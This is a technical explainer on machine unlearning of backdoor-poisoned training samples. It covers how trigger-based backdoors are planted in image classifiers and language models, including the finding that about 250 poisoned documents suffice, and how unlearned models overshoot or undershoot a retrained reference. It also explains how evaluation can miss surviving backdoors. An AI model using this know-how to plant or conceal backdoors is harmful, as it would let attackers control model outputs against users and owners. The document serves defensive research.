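# Overshooting the retrained model when unlearning backdoor-poisoned training samples

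## What are backdoor-poisoned samples, and what would retraining without them give?

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a trained machine-learning model that makes it give an output an attacker has chosen whenever the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On other inputs, the model behaves as its owner expects. Attackers often plant backdoors through data poisoning, which means adding training samples that pair the trigger with the output they want. The model learns this pairing along with everything else.

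If the owner later finds the poisoned samples and deletes them from the dataset, the trained model still has the backdoor. The owner can train a new model from scratch without those samples, but this takes about as long as the first training did. Machine unlearning takes less computation. It changes the existing model's parameters to try to approximate the model that retraining would have produced. The change can be too small and leave part of the backdoor working, go too far and move the model past the retrained one, or move it in a different direction. Researchers have mostly studied the parts of this problem separately, and much of what they know comes from removing ordinary samples rather than poisoned ones.

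### How a patch becomes a rule

*MUBox* (2025), a benchmark that compares 23 unlearning methods, includes a backdoor case using CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. The experimenters picked 5,000 of these at random, added a 4×4-pixel patch (the trigger) to the bottom right corner of each, and changed the label to class 0, "airplane". A frog with the patch, for example, is now labeled an airplane. They then trained a ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network, on the whole set. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) uses the term "dirty-label" for attacks that change the label like this. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger but keeps the true label.

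Training means searching for parameters (the network's adjustable numbers, millions of them here) that make a quantity called the loss small. The loss on one image is high when the network gives little probability to the image's label, and low when it gives a lot. The training loss is the average over all $n$ images:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;\,x_i,y_i)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $x_i$ for an image, $y_i$ for its label and $\ell$ for the loss on that one image.

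The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter. Each slope is how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. Training repeatedly moves the parameters a small step against the gradient. Curvature describes how the slopes change as the parameters move, and the Hessian is the full table of these changes, with one entry for every pair of parameters. Curvature matters for removal because it helps determine how far the lowest point of the loss moves when samples are deleted. Deleting samples tilts the loss surface, and the same tilt can move the lowest point a long way where the surface is nearly flat but only a little where it curves sharply.

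A patched frog labelled "airplane" has a high loss at first, so its gradient pushes the network towards answering "airplane" for that picture. The network could memorise such pictures one at a time, but all 5,000 poisoned images share the patch, which is much simpler to learn. Learning to respond to the patch lowers the loss on all of them at once. It barely changes the loss on the other 45,000 images, which have no patch, so their gradients do little to weaken the response.

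Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) looked for the rule inside the networks they built for *BadNets*, an early demonstration of the attack. In networks that read handwritten digits, they found first-layer filters that seemed dedicated to recognising the trigger. They found no such filters in networks that read traffic signs, but three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer fired only when the trigger was present. An unlearning method therefore cannot rely on the backdoor being in the same layer each time.

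### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Two numbers describe a backdoored classifier. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that it classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs from non-target classes that the classifier assigns to the attacker's target class. *BITE* (2022), a paper on backdoors in text classifiers, defines ASR this way.

The owner can't detect a backdoor from clean accuracy alone. In one of the digit experiments by Gu and colleagues, the backdoored network misclassified 0.48% of clean digits on average, compared with 0.50% for an honestly trained network. It also gave the attacker's label to more than 99% of digits with the trigger.

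A fall in ASR does not show which classes the model now assigns to triggered inputs. *BackdoorBench* (2024) adds robust accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that the model puts in their original class. If the model stops calling the patched frog an airplane and calls it a truck, ASR improves but robust accuracy does not. *Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem* (2025) also uses robust accuracy, under the name "backdoor accuracy".

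### The 250-document study

Most of the controlled experiments use small image classifiers, but backdoor poisoning is now a practical worry for language models too. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest poisoning study to date, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens (words or pieces of words). The backdoor worked if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

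At every model size, 250 such documents were enough to implant the backdoor, while 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. In these experiments, the attack's success depended on the absolute number of poisoned documents, and a bigger training set did not weaken the attack. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. The AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* points out that almost anyone can put text on the public internet, which makes this result worrying.

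Anthropic says on its page about the study that nobody yet knows whether the pattern holds for larger models or for behaviour more harmful than gibberish. The main experiments also measured success by perplexity, a score for how unpredictable the text is, rather than by ASR. But Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests whenever the trigger appeared.

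In one of their smaller experiments, they took a partly trained model, taught it to switch from English to German in response to a trigger, and then continued training on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. The ASR started near 100% and declined slowly, at a pace that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the training batches. They tested only three such settings and drew no general rule. Still, two backdoors with the same ASR can evidently differ in how well they withstand the same clean training, so a poisoned model's ASR is a poor guide to how large a correction it needs.

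### Forget set, retain set and the two kinds of unlearning

The samples the owner wants to remove form the forget set, and the rest form the retain set. In the CIFAR-10 case, the forget set is the 5,000 patched images with their false labels, and the retain set is the remaining 45,000 images. The retrained model is trained from scratch on the retain set, with the same procedure as before.

The retrained model is the natural reference because it was never trained on the poisoned samples, so however it classifies a patched frog, the attack is not the reason. It can still differ from the model that would have existed without the attack. In the CIFAR-10 case, the attacker altered 5,000 images in place, so retraining without them also loses the 5,000 clean originals. Gu and colleagues instead added patched copies to the training set, so deleting the copies restores the full original data. The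 reference also depends on the owner having found all the poison. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) and *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) both point out that poisoned samples left in the retain set can plant the backdoor again.

*Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg et al., 2024) sets out the standard definitions. Unlearning is exact if $U(A(S),S_F)$ has the same probability distribution as $A(S_R)$, where $S$ is the full training set, $S_F$ is the forget set, $S_R$ is the retain set, $A$ is the training procedure and $U$ is the unlearning procedure. That is, training on everything and then unlearning must yield each possible model with the same probability as training on the retain set alone.

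Approximate unlearning relaxes the equality. It asks that, for every set $O$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[U(A(S),S_F)\in O]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(S_R)\in O]+\delta$$

and that the same inequality hold with the two sides exchanged. With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both zero, the definition is exact unlearning again. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0$, a result that retraining would give 20% of the time may turn up at most about 22% of the time after unlearning. Certified removal is the name for methods that come with a proven bound of this sort. In practice people also use "approximate unlearning" more loosely, for any method that changes a trained model's parameters to make it resemble the retrained one, and for neural networks they usually check the resemblance by experiment.

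### What retraining costs

Retraining a small network takes little time. *Adversarial Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports about 15 minutes for retraining on CIFAR-10 and about 13 on CIFAR-100, a version with a hundred classes. On CIFAR-100, removal took 0.39 minutes by brief fine-tuning and 0.20 by gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set. The ratio of removal time to retraining time matters because it can carry over to models that take weeks to train. Of the 22 methods that *MUBox* timed, 17 took less than a tenth of the retraining time, but one took eight times as long as retraining.

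The 13-billion-parameter model in the 250-document study trained on 260 billion tokens, of which about 420,000 were poisoned. To remove the poisoned tokens by retraining, its owner would have to process nearly all 260 billion again, and repeat the process if they found another batch of poisoned samples.

SISA aims to make exact unlearning faster than full retraining. It splits the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and retrains only the models whose shards contained deleted samples. In the *MUBox* experiments, SISA with five shards took 96.5% of the full retraining time to remove 1,000 images. Its test accuracy before any removal was about 84%, compared with 93% for a single model trained on all the data.

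### Many retrained models, and an ASR above zero

A neural network's parameters start at random values, and the training images usually arrive in random order, so two runs on the same retain set end at different parameters. Strictly speaking, "the retrained model" is a distribution of models, and any one retrained model is a single draw from it. Retraining to the minimum always leads to the same parameters only for simpler, strictly convex problems, where the loss surface is a bowl with one lowest point.

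Retrained models vary little in average accuracy. *Adversarial Machine Unlearning* reports a test accuracy of 92.91% for retrained CIFAR-10 models, with a spread of 0.22 percentage points. But two models that each misclassify 7% of the test images may misclassify different ones, and one retrained model may confidently classify a particular patched frog as "frog" while another is less confident or gets it wrong. Language models also vary between training runs, so Anthropic and its partners trained three models with different random seeds for each configuration, 72 models in all.

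A retrained model has not learned to link the patch to the target class, but it will still put some triggered inputs there through ordinary error, such as mistaking a bird for an airplane. In the CIFAR-10 case, *MUBox* reports an ASR of around 10% for the retrained model. The benchmark counted all test images, including the real airplanes that make up a tenth of the test set, and the model is right to call those airplanes. The 10% is therefore not a sign of a leftover backdoor.

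A model retrained without the poisoned samples would probably still classify a few patched images as "airplane" by ordinary error. In the benchmark's experiments with ordinary forget sets, retrained networks scored about 93% on the test set. If the retrained model in the backdoor case does equally well on patched images, and its errors, about 7%, are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, then a little under 1% of patched images from other classes would be classified as "airplane". Real errors are not so even, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

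What counts as a good ASR therefore depends on whether the count includes the target class. *Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem* aims for an ASR near random guessing, which is 10% with ten classes. A sound retrained model will score about 10% if the target class is included. If it is left out, 10% would be more than ten times the estimate above, and a model with that ASR might well still have part of its backdoor.

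The trigger can also cause mistakes in a model trained without poisoned samples. Gu and colleagues tested such a model, a traffic-sign network, on signs with a yellow square the size of a Post-it note. Its average accuracy was 82.0%, against 90.0% on clean signs. A 4×4 patch covers less than 2% of a CIFAR-10 image and probably does less harm, but the amount of harm can't be worked out from clean error rates alone. To find the ASR that an unlearned model should have, someone has to retrain several models without the poisoned samples and test them on images with the trigger.

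## What does it mean to overshoot the retrained model?

An unlearned model overshoots when it passes the retrained model and undershoots when it stops short of it. Both terms depend on the measure used, which could be a parameter, the loss on the forget set, or the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's class. The same model can overshoot on one measure and undershoot on another.

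For any one measure, let $m_o$ be its value in the original, backdoored model, $m_r$ its value in the retrained model and $m_u$ its value in the unlearned model. The share of the distance that unlearning has covered is

$$s=\frac{m_u-m_o}{m_r-m_o}$$

At $s=1$ the unlearned model matches the retrained one. A value between 0 and 1 is an undershoot, a value above 1 is an overshoot, and a negative value means the model moved away from the retrained one. Retrained models vary slightly, so a value just above 1 counts as an overshoot only if it falls outside their normal spread.

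### A model with one parameter

As a hypothetical example, suppose a model has a single parameter $w$, which sets how strongly the patch pushes the model's answer towards "airplane". The loss on the retain set is $40w^2$, which is lowest at $w=0$, where the patch has no effect. The loss on the poisoned samples is $10(w-1)^2$, which is lowest at $w=1$.

Training on all the data minimises the sum of the two losses. The slope of the sum is $80w+20(w-1)=100w-20$, which is zero at $w=0.2$, so the poisoned model ends up there. Retraining on the retain set alone gives $w=0$.

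At $w=0.2$, the gradient of the poison loss is $20(0.2-1)=-16$. To unlearn, the owner multiplies this gradient by a scale and adds the result to $w$, which lowers $w$ and raises the poison loss. A Newton update uses a scale of 1/80 because the curvature of the retain loss is 80. An influence-function update uses 1/100 because the curvature of the full loss is 100. The last row of the table uses a scale of 0.02, which the owner set by hand.

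| Update | Scale | New $w$ | Share covered, $s$ | Poison loss | Retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.2 | 0 | 6.40 | 1.60 |
| Influence function | 1/100 | 0.04 | 0.8 | 9.22 | 0.06 |
| Newton | 1/80 | 0 | 1 | 10.00 | 0 |
| Hand-set rate | 0.02 | −0.12 | 1.6 | 12.54 | 0.58 |

All three updates go in the same direction and differ only in length. The Newton update reaches the retrained model exactly because both losses here are parabolas.

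At $w=-0.12$ the patch still affects the model, but it now counts as evidence against "airplane", so a real airplane with the patch on it might be misclassified. The owner could easily miss this, because the retain loss has dropped from 1.60 to 0.58, which looks like an improvement. The retain loss is above its minimum on both sides of the retrained model, so the owner can't tell from its value alone which side the model is on.

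### Overshoot in parameters

With more than one parameter, an update can also miss the retrained model by moving sideways. The right direction is along the straight line from the original parameters to the retrained ones. The part of the update along this line can be too long or too short, and any part at right angles to it is sideways movement.

Overshooting the retrained model is well defined only if that model is a single point. *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (2025) notes that the retain loss has a unique minimum in the underparameterised case, where there is enough data to determine the parameters. Large neural networks usually have far more parameters than the data can determine, so many different settings fit the retain set equally well. Defining the retrained model then requires an extra rule for choosing among them.

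*Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) lists other problems with measuring the distance between two networks' parameters. Reordering a network's neurons can move its parameters a long way without changing its outputs. The distance also includes the ordinary difference between two training runs on the same data. Nobody knows how small the distance should be for a good match.

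Distance also doesn't show the direction of the error. In the one-parameter example, $w=0.12$ and $w=-0.12$ are equally far from the retrained model, but one undershoots it and the other overshoots it. For neural networks, it is therefore more useful to define overshoot by the model's outputs.

### Overshoot in loss

The target for each sample in the forget set is the loss that a retrained model would have on it. Georgiev and colleagues point out that this target isn't always higher than the original loss. If the retain set contains similar pictures, a retrained model may do as well on a deleted picture as the original model did.

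A retrained model would normally classify a poisoned picture of a frog labeled "airplane" as a frog. Unlearning should therefore raise the loss on the false label a lot, but only to a finite value. If the retrained model gives "airplane" a probability of 1%, the target loss is $-\ln 0.01$, or about 4.6. An unlearned model that gives it a probability of one in a million has a loss of about 13.8, three times the target, though both models may classify the picture as a frog.

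Hayes and colleagues saw signs of this kind of overshoot in a language model. They fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on 1,000 ordinary prompts and responses plus 300 planted ones: 100 random strings, 100 pieces of invented private information, and 100 harmless questions with false or adversarial answers. Then they tried to remove one group at a time by training further on the retained data. They checked the result with an attack that uses the loss on a sample to predict whether a model has unlearned that sample or never trained on it.

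On the random strings, the attack did worst after two epochs (passes through the data). It began to improve from the third epoch, and by the tenth it worked as well as it had before any unlearning. Hayes and colleagues call this "over-unlearning" and explain that an extremely large loss can make a sample recognisable again. On the false answers, the attack's accuracy fell slowly throughout and never went below 80%, which suggests that ten epochs were too few. These answers had no trigger, so the experiment doesn't cover backdoors, but it does show that the right stopping point can depend on the kind of sample the owner wants to remove.

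### Overshoot in behaviour

On triggered inputs, the usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), which can show an undershoot when the average loss shows an overshoot. Suppose a retrained model gives "airplane" a probability of 1% on each of two patched frogs, for an average loss of 4.6 on the false labels. The unlearned model gives it 60% on the first frog and one in a million on the second. Its losses are 0.5 and 13.8, so its average loss of about 7.2 overshoots the retrained model's. But it still classifies the first frog as an airplane, so its ASR is 50%, an undershoot compared with the retrained model's 0%.

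Some researchers don't aim for the retrained model's ASR. In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025) say that the defender should reduce the ASR to zero. They work with CLIP, a model that links images to text. Their method trains the backdoored model a little more on images with the trigger, records how the parameters change, and subtracts a multiple of that change. A larger multiple moves the model further from the backdoor. In their CIFAR-100 experiment with a square patch, the ASR fell from 99.96% to 0.02% and clean accuracy fell from 88.8% to 85.6%.

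A retrained model would probably not reach 0.02%. The same rough estimate as for CIFAR-10 gives about 0.1%, with errors on 11% of the patched images and 99 wrong classes. The method therefore seems to overshoot slightly, but a difference this small hardly matters to someone who only wants to stop the attack.

The choice of target matters more when the owner has found only part of the poison. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) uses "untraining" for matching a model that never trained on the listed samples, and "unlearning" for removing the whole behaviour that those samples represent. If half of the poisoned images are still in the retain set, a retrained model may well have the backdoor too. In that case, a model with an ASR of zero overshoots the retrained model by a wide margin, as the owner intended. In this report, "overshoot" always means going past the retrained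 model, whether or not the result is harmful.

A low ASR can also hide an undershoot. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) searches for alternative triggers, which are other patterns that activate the same backdoor, and fine-tunes backdoored models on correctly labeled images containing these patterns. On CIFAR-10, the ASR stayed above 95% for three of the attacks, even with the pattern used in fine-tuning. For a fourth attack, it fell to near-random levels on CIFAR-10 but stayed high on CIFAR-100. The paper's explanation is that the backdoor responds to a family of patterns, so suppressing one leaves others that work.

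*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) warned that attackers can reactivate a backdoor from features that remain after a defence has brought the ASR very low. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) makes a similar point about unlearning in general, that a model's outputs can look right while its internal representations (the numbers it computes just before the final answer) still differ from a retrained model's and contain recoverable information about the forget set.

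### Sideways movement and collapse

In trigger shifting, the unlearned model classifies a frog image with the trigger patch as a truck instead of an airplane. The attack success rate (ASR) may fall to exactly the retrained model's level, so by that measure the model has neither overshot nor undershot, even though the trigger still controls its prediction.

Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, trace this to the gradient of the loss. A classifier computes a score for each class and turns the scores into probabilities $p_k$. If $z_k$ is the score for class $k$ and $y^*$ is the attacker's target class, the loss on a poisoned sample has the slopes

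$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_{y^*}}=p_{y^*}-1,\qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k}=p_k\quad (k\neq y^*)$$

Gradient ascent follows these slopes upwards, which lowers the target class's score and raises every other class's score in proportion to that class's current probability. The formula doesn't favour the true class. If the model already assigns "truck" a slightly higher probability than "frog", the score for "truck" rises more.

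With only two classes, shifting can cause errors on the attacker's target class. Suppose the trigger makes a sentiment classifier call every review positive. When gradient ascent pushes a triggered negative review out of "positive", the only other label is "negative", which is correct. But the model may now also label positive reviews with the trigger as negative. The ASR leaves out inputs whose true class is the target, so it can't detect this reversal. Detecting it requires testing triggered inputs from every class, including the target class.

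Collapse is a different failure, in which the model stops working on inputs of all kinds. *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), a report on an entry in a language-model unlearning competition, describes a model that often answered questions with a string of sixes after unlearning. Its score on 50 general-knowledge questions, such as the capital of France, fell from 0.88 to 0.35.

A collapsed model is easy to spot from its clean accuracy, but it can still pass some other tests. A classifier that guesses at random among ten classes has an ASR of about 10%, the same as a sound retrained model if ASR is measured on samples that include the target class. Georgiev and colleagues call such a collapse "catastrophic unlearning" and note that a random classifier would also withstand the kind of attack that Hayes and colleagues used, because the classifier treats unlearned and unseen samples alike.

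### "Over-unlearning" and "over-forgetting"

The literature uses "over-unlearning" and "over-forgetting" in several ways. Hayes and colleagues use "over-unlearning" for passing the retrained model's loss. *Towards Natural Machine Unlearning* (2024) uses "over-forgetting" for a model that gets every forgotten sample wrong, which a retrained model usually wouldn't do. In the competition report, "over-forgetting" refers to the sixes and the lost general knowledge.

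More often, the words refer to harm to the model's performance on data it should have kept. *Unlearning for Federated Online Learning to Rank* (2025) defines "over-unlearning" as accidentally forgetting such data, and checks for it by comparing the unlearned model with a retrained one. *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses the word for an attack in which a user mixes extra material into the samples they ask to delete so that the model loses more than it should. Unlearning can cause this kind of harm whether the model has overshot the retrained model on the forget set or not yet reached it.

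Ha, Park and Yoon (2026), in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, propose a score for the harm, called OU@ε. They study the removal of whole classes, and they expect most of the damage to fall on retained images that resemble the forgotten class. Their score doesn't need any retained images. It starts from the forgotten images and changes each one slightly, by at most ε, to push it towards the boundary with another class. It then compares two sets of class probabilities on these altered images:

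$$\mathrm{OU}@\varepsilon=\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[D\big(\tilde{\sigma}_o(x')\,\|\,\sigma_u(x')\big)\big]$$

Here $x'$ is an altered image and $\sigma_u$ gives the unlearned model's probabilities. $\tilde{\sigma}_o$ gives the original model's probabilities after setting the forgotten class's probability to zero and scaling up the others to sum to one. $D$ measures how much the two differ, and a higher score means more over-unlearning.

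OU@ε compares a model with the original model, so a retrained model doesn't score zero. On CIFAR-10, the retrained model scored 0.2384, worse than seven of the nine existing unlearning methods that Ha and colleagues tested. Their own method, Spotter, scored as low as 0.0139, partly because it trains on nearly the same quantity. They accept the difference from retraining because they regard retraining as an imperfect standard when the aim is to remove a whole class. But OU@ε alone doesn't show whether a model is close to a retrained one or has overshot it.

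The score is also a poor fit for backdoors. The owner wants to keep the airplane class, so setting that class to zero makes no sense for real airplanes. A slightly altered copy of a patched frog still has the patch, so the owner also wants to change the original model's output for that copy.

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, measured the harm against a retrained model instead. They found that it concentrates on images whose internal representations are close to those of the forget set, and named this localized collateral forgetting. In the simple case of linear regression, they proved that if the owner deletes a sample $x_f$ by running gradient ascent on it, the extra squared error on a retained sample $x_q$, compared with retraining, is roughly proportional to $\langle x_q,x_f\rangle^2$. This is large when the two samples point in similar directions and zero when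 they are at right angles.

In their main experiment, they removed half of the couch pictures from CIFAR-100. After gradient ascent, the network's accuracy on all retained images was 98.6%, close to the retrained network's 99.9%. The results for couches alone were much worse:

| Couch pictures | Retrained | After gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 47.4% | 68.6% |
| Retained | 99.7% | 66.6% |
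| Test set | 49.6% | 31.0% |

Gradient ascent undershot on the deleted couches, because the network still recognised more of them than a retrained one would. It very probably overshot on the test couches, where it left the network recognising 31.0%, compared with 49.6% for the retrained network. The original network should have started above 49.6%, because it had trained on twice as many couches as the retrained one. Stopping earlier would have made the undershoot worse, and continuing would probably have done more damage to the other couches.

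Dolgova and Stich deleted correctly labelled pictures, so their result only suggests what might happen with poisoned ones. A backdoored network classifies both patched frogs and real airplanes as "airplane", and it may represent them similarly. If it does, gradient ascent on the patched frogs would mostly harm accuracy on real airplanes. The model's owner can test for this by measuring clean accuracy on the target class separately, because an average over ten classes would hide much of the drop.

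## How is an unlearned model compared with retrained ones?

To say that an unlearned model has overshot, an experimenter needs to know the retrained model's score on the same measure and how much that score varies between training runs. A single retrained model can't show the variation. The experimenter also needs more than one unlearned model, because unlearning starts from a trained model and inherits the randomness of its training. For a backdoor, the comparison has four steps:

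1. Train several models on the full poisoned dataset, each with its own random seed, and check that the backdoor works in all of them.
2. Unlearn the same forget set from each one.
3. Train several models from scratch on the retain set.
4. Give both groups the same inputs, with and without the trigger, and compare the distributions of their outputs.

The experimenter should choose the unlearning settings without looking at the retrained models. The owner of a real poisoned model has no retrained model to tune against, so tuning against one in an experiment would make the method look better than it is.

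Comparing distributions reveals errors that are missed when only averages are compared. Suppose the retrained models have attack success rates (ASRs) between 0.9% and 1.5%, with an average of 1.2%, and five unlearned models have ASRs of 0%, 0%, 0%, 3% and 3%. The unlearned models also average 1.2%, but none of them falls within the retrained range, since the three at 0% overshot and the two at 3% undershot.

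### How much retrained models differ from each other

The spread among retrained models is the standard for judging an unlearned one. Yong, Ong and Chan, in *Erased, but Not Gone*, trained ten retrained models as a reference and held out another as a control, since a mismatch found in the control would mean the test was faulty. They resampled the ten models 10,000 times, built a range from the differences between pairs of retrained models, and counted how often each unlearned model fell outside it. A model that fell outside at least 95% of the time had a detectable mismatch. A rate of 5% or less showed no sign of a mismatch, and anything in between was inconclusive. They add that passing the test doesn't certify complete forgetting.

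If someone retrains ten models and then an eleventh in the same way, the eleventh has a 2 in 11 chance (18%) of scoring outside the range of the first ten. An unlearned model that scores just outside that range is therefore weak evidence of overshoot. With 39 retrained models, the chance that one more would score outside their range falls to 5%.

This comparison takes far more compute than the retraining that unlearning is supposed to avoid. Researchers can do it on small networks to test whether a method works, but the owner of a large model has to assume that a method that passed those tests will behave the same way on their model.

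### Why the comparison uses outputs

The formal definition of approximate unlearning compares distributions of whole models. Georgiev and colleagues point out that checking it directly would mean comparing distributions over millions or billions of dimensions for every likely forget set. Experimenters therefore test whether the unlearned and retrained models give similar outputs, as the definition implies they should.

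Measuring the distance between parameters is easier, but it picks up harmless differences, such as the order of the neurons, and doesn't show whether the unlearned model has undershot or overshot the retrained one. It also counts every parameter equally, even though a small change to the filters that respond to the patch in a backdoored network may matter more than a large change elsewhere.

### KLoM

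KLoM, short for KL divergence of margins, is the measure that Georgiev and colleagues introduced in the same paper as Datamodel Matching, an unlearning method. A margin is a single number for how strongly a classifier favours one class over all the others. If the classifier gives that class a probability of $p$, a common choice is

$$\text{margin}=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

which is zero at 50%, about 4.6 at 99% and about −4.6 at 1%. For a patched frog, the useful margin is the one for the attacker's class, "airplane".

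The experimenter picks one input $x$, records its margin in every retrained model and every unlearned model, and sorts the margins into intervals. Let $P_x(m)$ be the share of retrained models whose margin falls in interval $m$, and $Q_x(m)$ the share of unlearned models. Then

$$\mathrm{KLoM}(x)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_x\,\|\,Q_x)=\sum_m P_x(m)\,\ln\frac{P_x(m)}{Q_x(m)}$$

The result is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. If an interval contains retrained models but no unlearned ones, the sum is infinite, so an experimenter with few models has to use wide intervals or smooth the counts. Even two batches of retrained models won't give exactly zero, and their KLoM is the lowest score an unlearning method can be expected to reach.

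Georgiev and colleagues repeat this for inputs from the forget set, the retain set and a validation set that no model trained on. For each group they report the 95th percentile, which shows how bad the match is on the worst inputs, and they also average these figures across the groups. For a backdoor, the experimenter should add a fourth group of new images with the trigger, because the forget set contains only triggered images that the original model trained on, and an ordinary validation set contains no triggered images.

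Georgiev and colleagues note that an unlearned model can be compared with any distribution of useful models that doesn't depend on the forget set, not just retrained ones. An owner who still has the 5,000 clean originals from the CIFAR-10 case could use models trained on the repaired dataset. That comparison would measure how well unlearning undid the attack. An unlearned model could overshoot the retrained models but not the models trained on repaired data, or the reverse.

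KLoM has no sign, so it can't show overshoot by itself. If the margins in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread $\sigma$, and the averages are $\mu_r$ for the retrained models and $\mu_u$ for the unlearned ones, the formula becomes

$$\mathrm{KLoM}(x)=\frac{(\mu_u-\mu_r)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

and the square removes the direction. The table gives invented margins for "airplane" on one patched frog. Its last column is the share of the distance that unlearning has covered, calculated from the average margins.

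| Models | Average margin | Spread | Probability of "airplane" at the average | KLoM | Share covered, $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.0 | 1 | 99.8% | 56.2 | 0 |
| Retrained | −4.6 | 1 | 1.0% | 0 | 1 |
| Method A | −2.6 | 1 | 6.9% | 2.0 | 0.81 |
| Method B | −6.6 | 1 | 0.14% | 2.0 | 1.19 |
| Method C | −4.6 | 0.5 | 1.0% | 0.8 | 1 |

Methods A and B have the same KLoM, but A undershoots the retrained models and B overshoots them. Method C matches the retrained models' average margin but still has a KLoM of 0.8, because its margins vary less from model to model than theirs do. The average margin alone would not show this difference, so it should be reported together with KLoM.

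Averaging $s$ over many inputs has the same problem, because overshoot on some images cancels undershoot on others. It is better to report the share of inputs where the method overshoots and the share where it undershoots.

### U-LiRA

U-LiRA is a membership-inference test, in which an attacker tries to work out from a model's outputs whether a particular sample was in its training data. Hayes and colleagues used this attack, and Georgiev and colleagues call it the strongest existing evaluation for this kind of unlearning. They describe the procedure as follows.

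The experimenter sets aside a small validation set, fixes a forget set, and draws several training sets from the remaining data. They train a model on each training set and unlearn the forget set from every model. They toss a coin to choose a sample from either the forget set or the validation set, and show the attacker an unlearned model's margin on it. The attacker guesses which set the sample came from. The best possible guess uses the likelihood ratio, which is how probable that margin would be for an unlearned sample divided by how probable it would be for a validation sample. U-LiRA estimates both probabilities from the models.

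If unlearning worked perfectly, the attacker would be right half the time. If a method satisfies the formal definition with parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, the attacker's accuracy can't exceed $\tfrac12 e^{\varepsilon}+\delta$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0$, this limit is about 55%.

U-LiRA's weakness is that it compares an unlearned model's outputs on some samples with its outputs on others, never with a retrained model's outputs. A network that unlearning has reduced to random guessing therefore passes, because its outputs are similar for both kinds of sample. KLoM compares the same network with retrained ones. On an ordinary image, where retrained models give the true class a probability of 99%, their average margin is 4.6, while a network that gives every class about 10% has a margin of about −2.2. If the margins have a standard deviation of 1 among both the retrained and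 the unlearned models, KLoM is about 23.

Poisoned samples cause another problem for this form of the test. If the validation set contains ordinary images, the attacker can easily tell them from patched frogs labelled "airplane", even when the model has been perfectly retrained. If it instead contains new patched images with false labels, a model with its backdoor fully intact could pass, because it answers "airplane" for any image with the patch, whether or not it trained on that image. KLoM avoids both problems because it compares the retrained and unlearned models on the same patched image.

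### What to report for a backdoor

Margins are useful for research, but anyone deploying the model also needs to know which classes it predicts. For triggered inputs, this requires reporting the ASR, the accuracy on the true class (which *BackdoorBench* calls robust accuracy), and the full distribution of predicted classes for both the unlearned model and the retrained ones.

Here is an invented case with 9,000 patched images, 1,000 from each of the nine classes other than "airplane". The figures are the share of images with each kind of prediction.

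| Prediction | Original | Retrained | Unlearned model D | Unlearned model E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Airplane" (ASR) | 99.0% | 1.2% | 0% | 3.0% |
| True class | 0.9% | 93.0% | 41.0% | 91.0% |
| Another wrong class | 0.1% | 5.8% | 59.0% | 6.0% |

Model E matches the retrained model much better than D does, although D has the lowest ASR and would rank first on ASR alone. Turning the retrained model's column into D's would require changing the category of 53.2% of the images, compared with 2.0% for E.

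On ASR, model D has moved 1.01 times the distance from the original model to the retrained one, a slight overshoot, but on true-class accuracy it has moved only 0.44 of the distance. Model E has moved 0.98 of the distance on both. Calling D "over-unlearned" would be accurate for ASR but misleading for true-class accuracy, since D still misclassifies most patched images.

The last row of the table needs to be split by class. If most of D's 59% are truck predictions, the patch still controls the prediction but its target has changed to truck, which is trigger shifting. If the mistakes are spread over many classes, the patch may be confusing the model, or the model may have become worse at everything. Accuracy on the same 9,000 images without the patch distinguishes these two explanations. The experimenter should also test patched airplanes, which the ASR leaves out.

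The number of test images also matters, because a good ASR is close to zero. With 9,000 images, the standard error on a true ASR of 1.2% is about 0.1 percentage points. With 100 images, a retrained model with the same true ASR would score exactly 0% about 30% of the time, so an unlearned model's ASR of 0% couldn't count as an overshoot.

### Representations

*Erased, but Not Gone* proves that matching outputs don't imply matching internal representations. For example, if you double every number in a network's representation and halve the weights applied to those numbers, the outputs don't change. Such a difference is harmless, so the experiments use centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score that ignores it.

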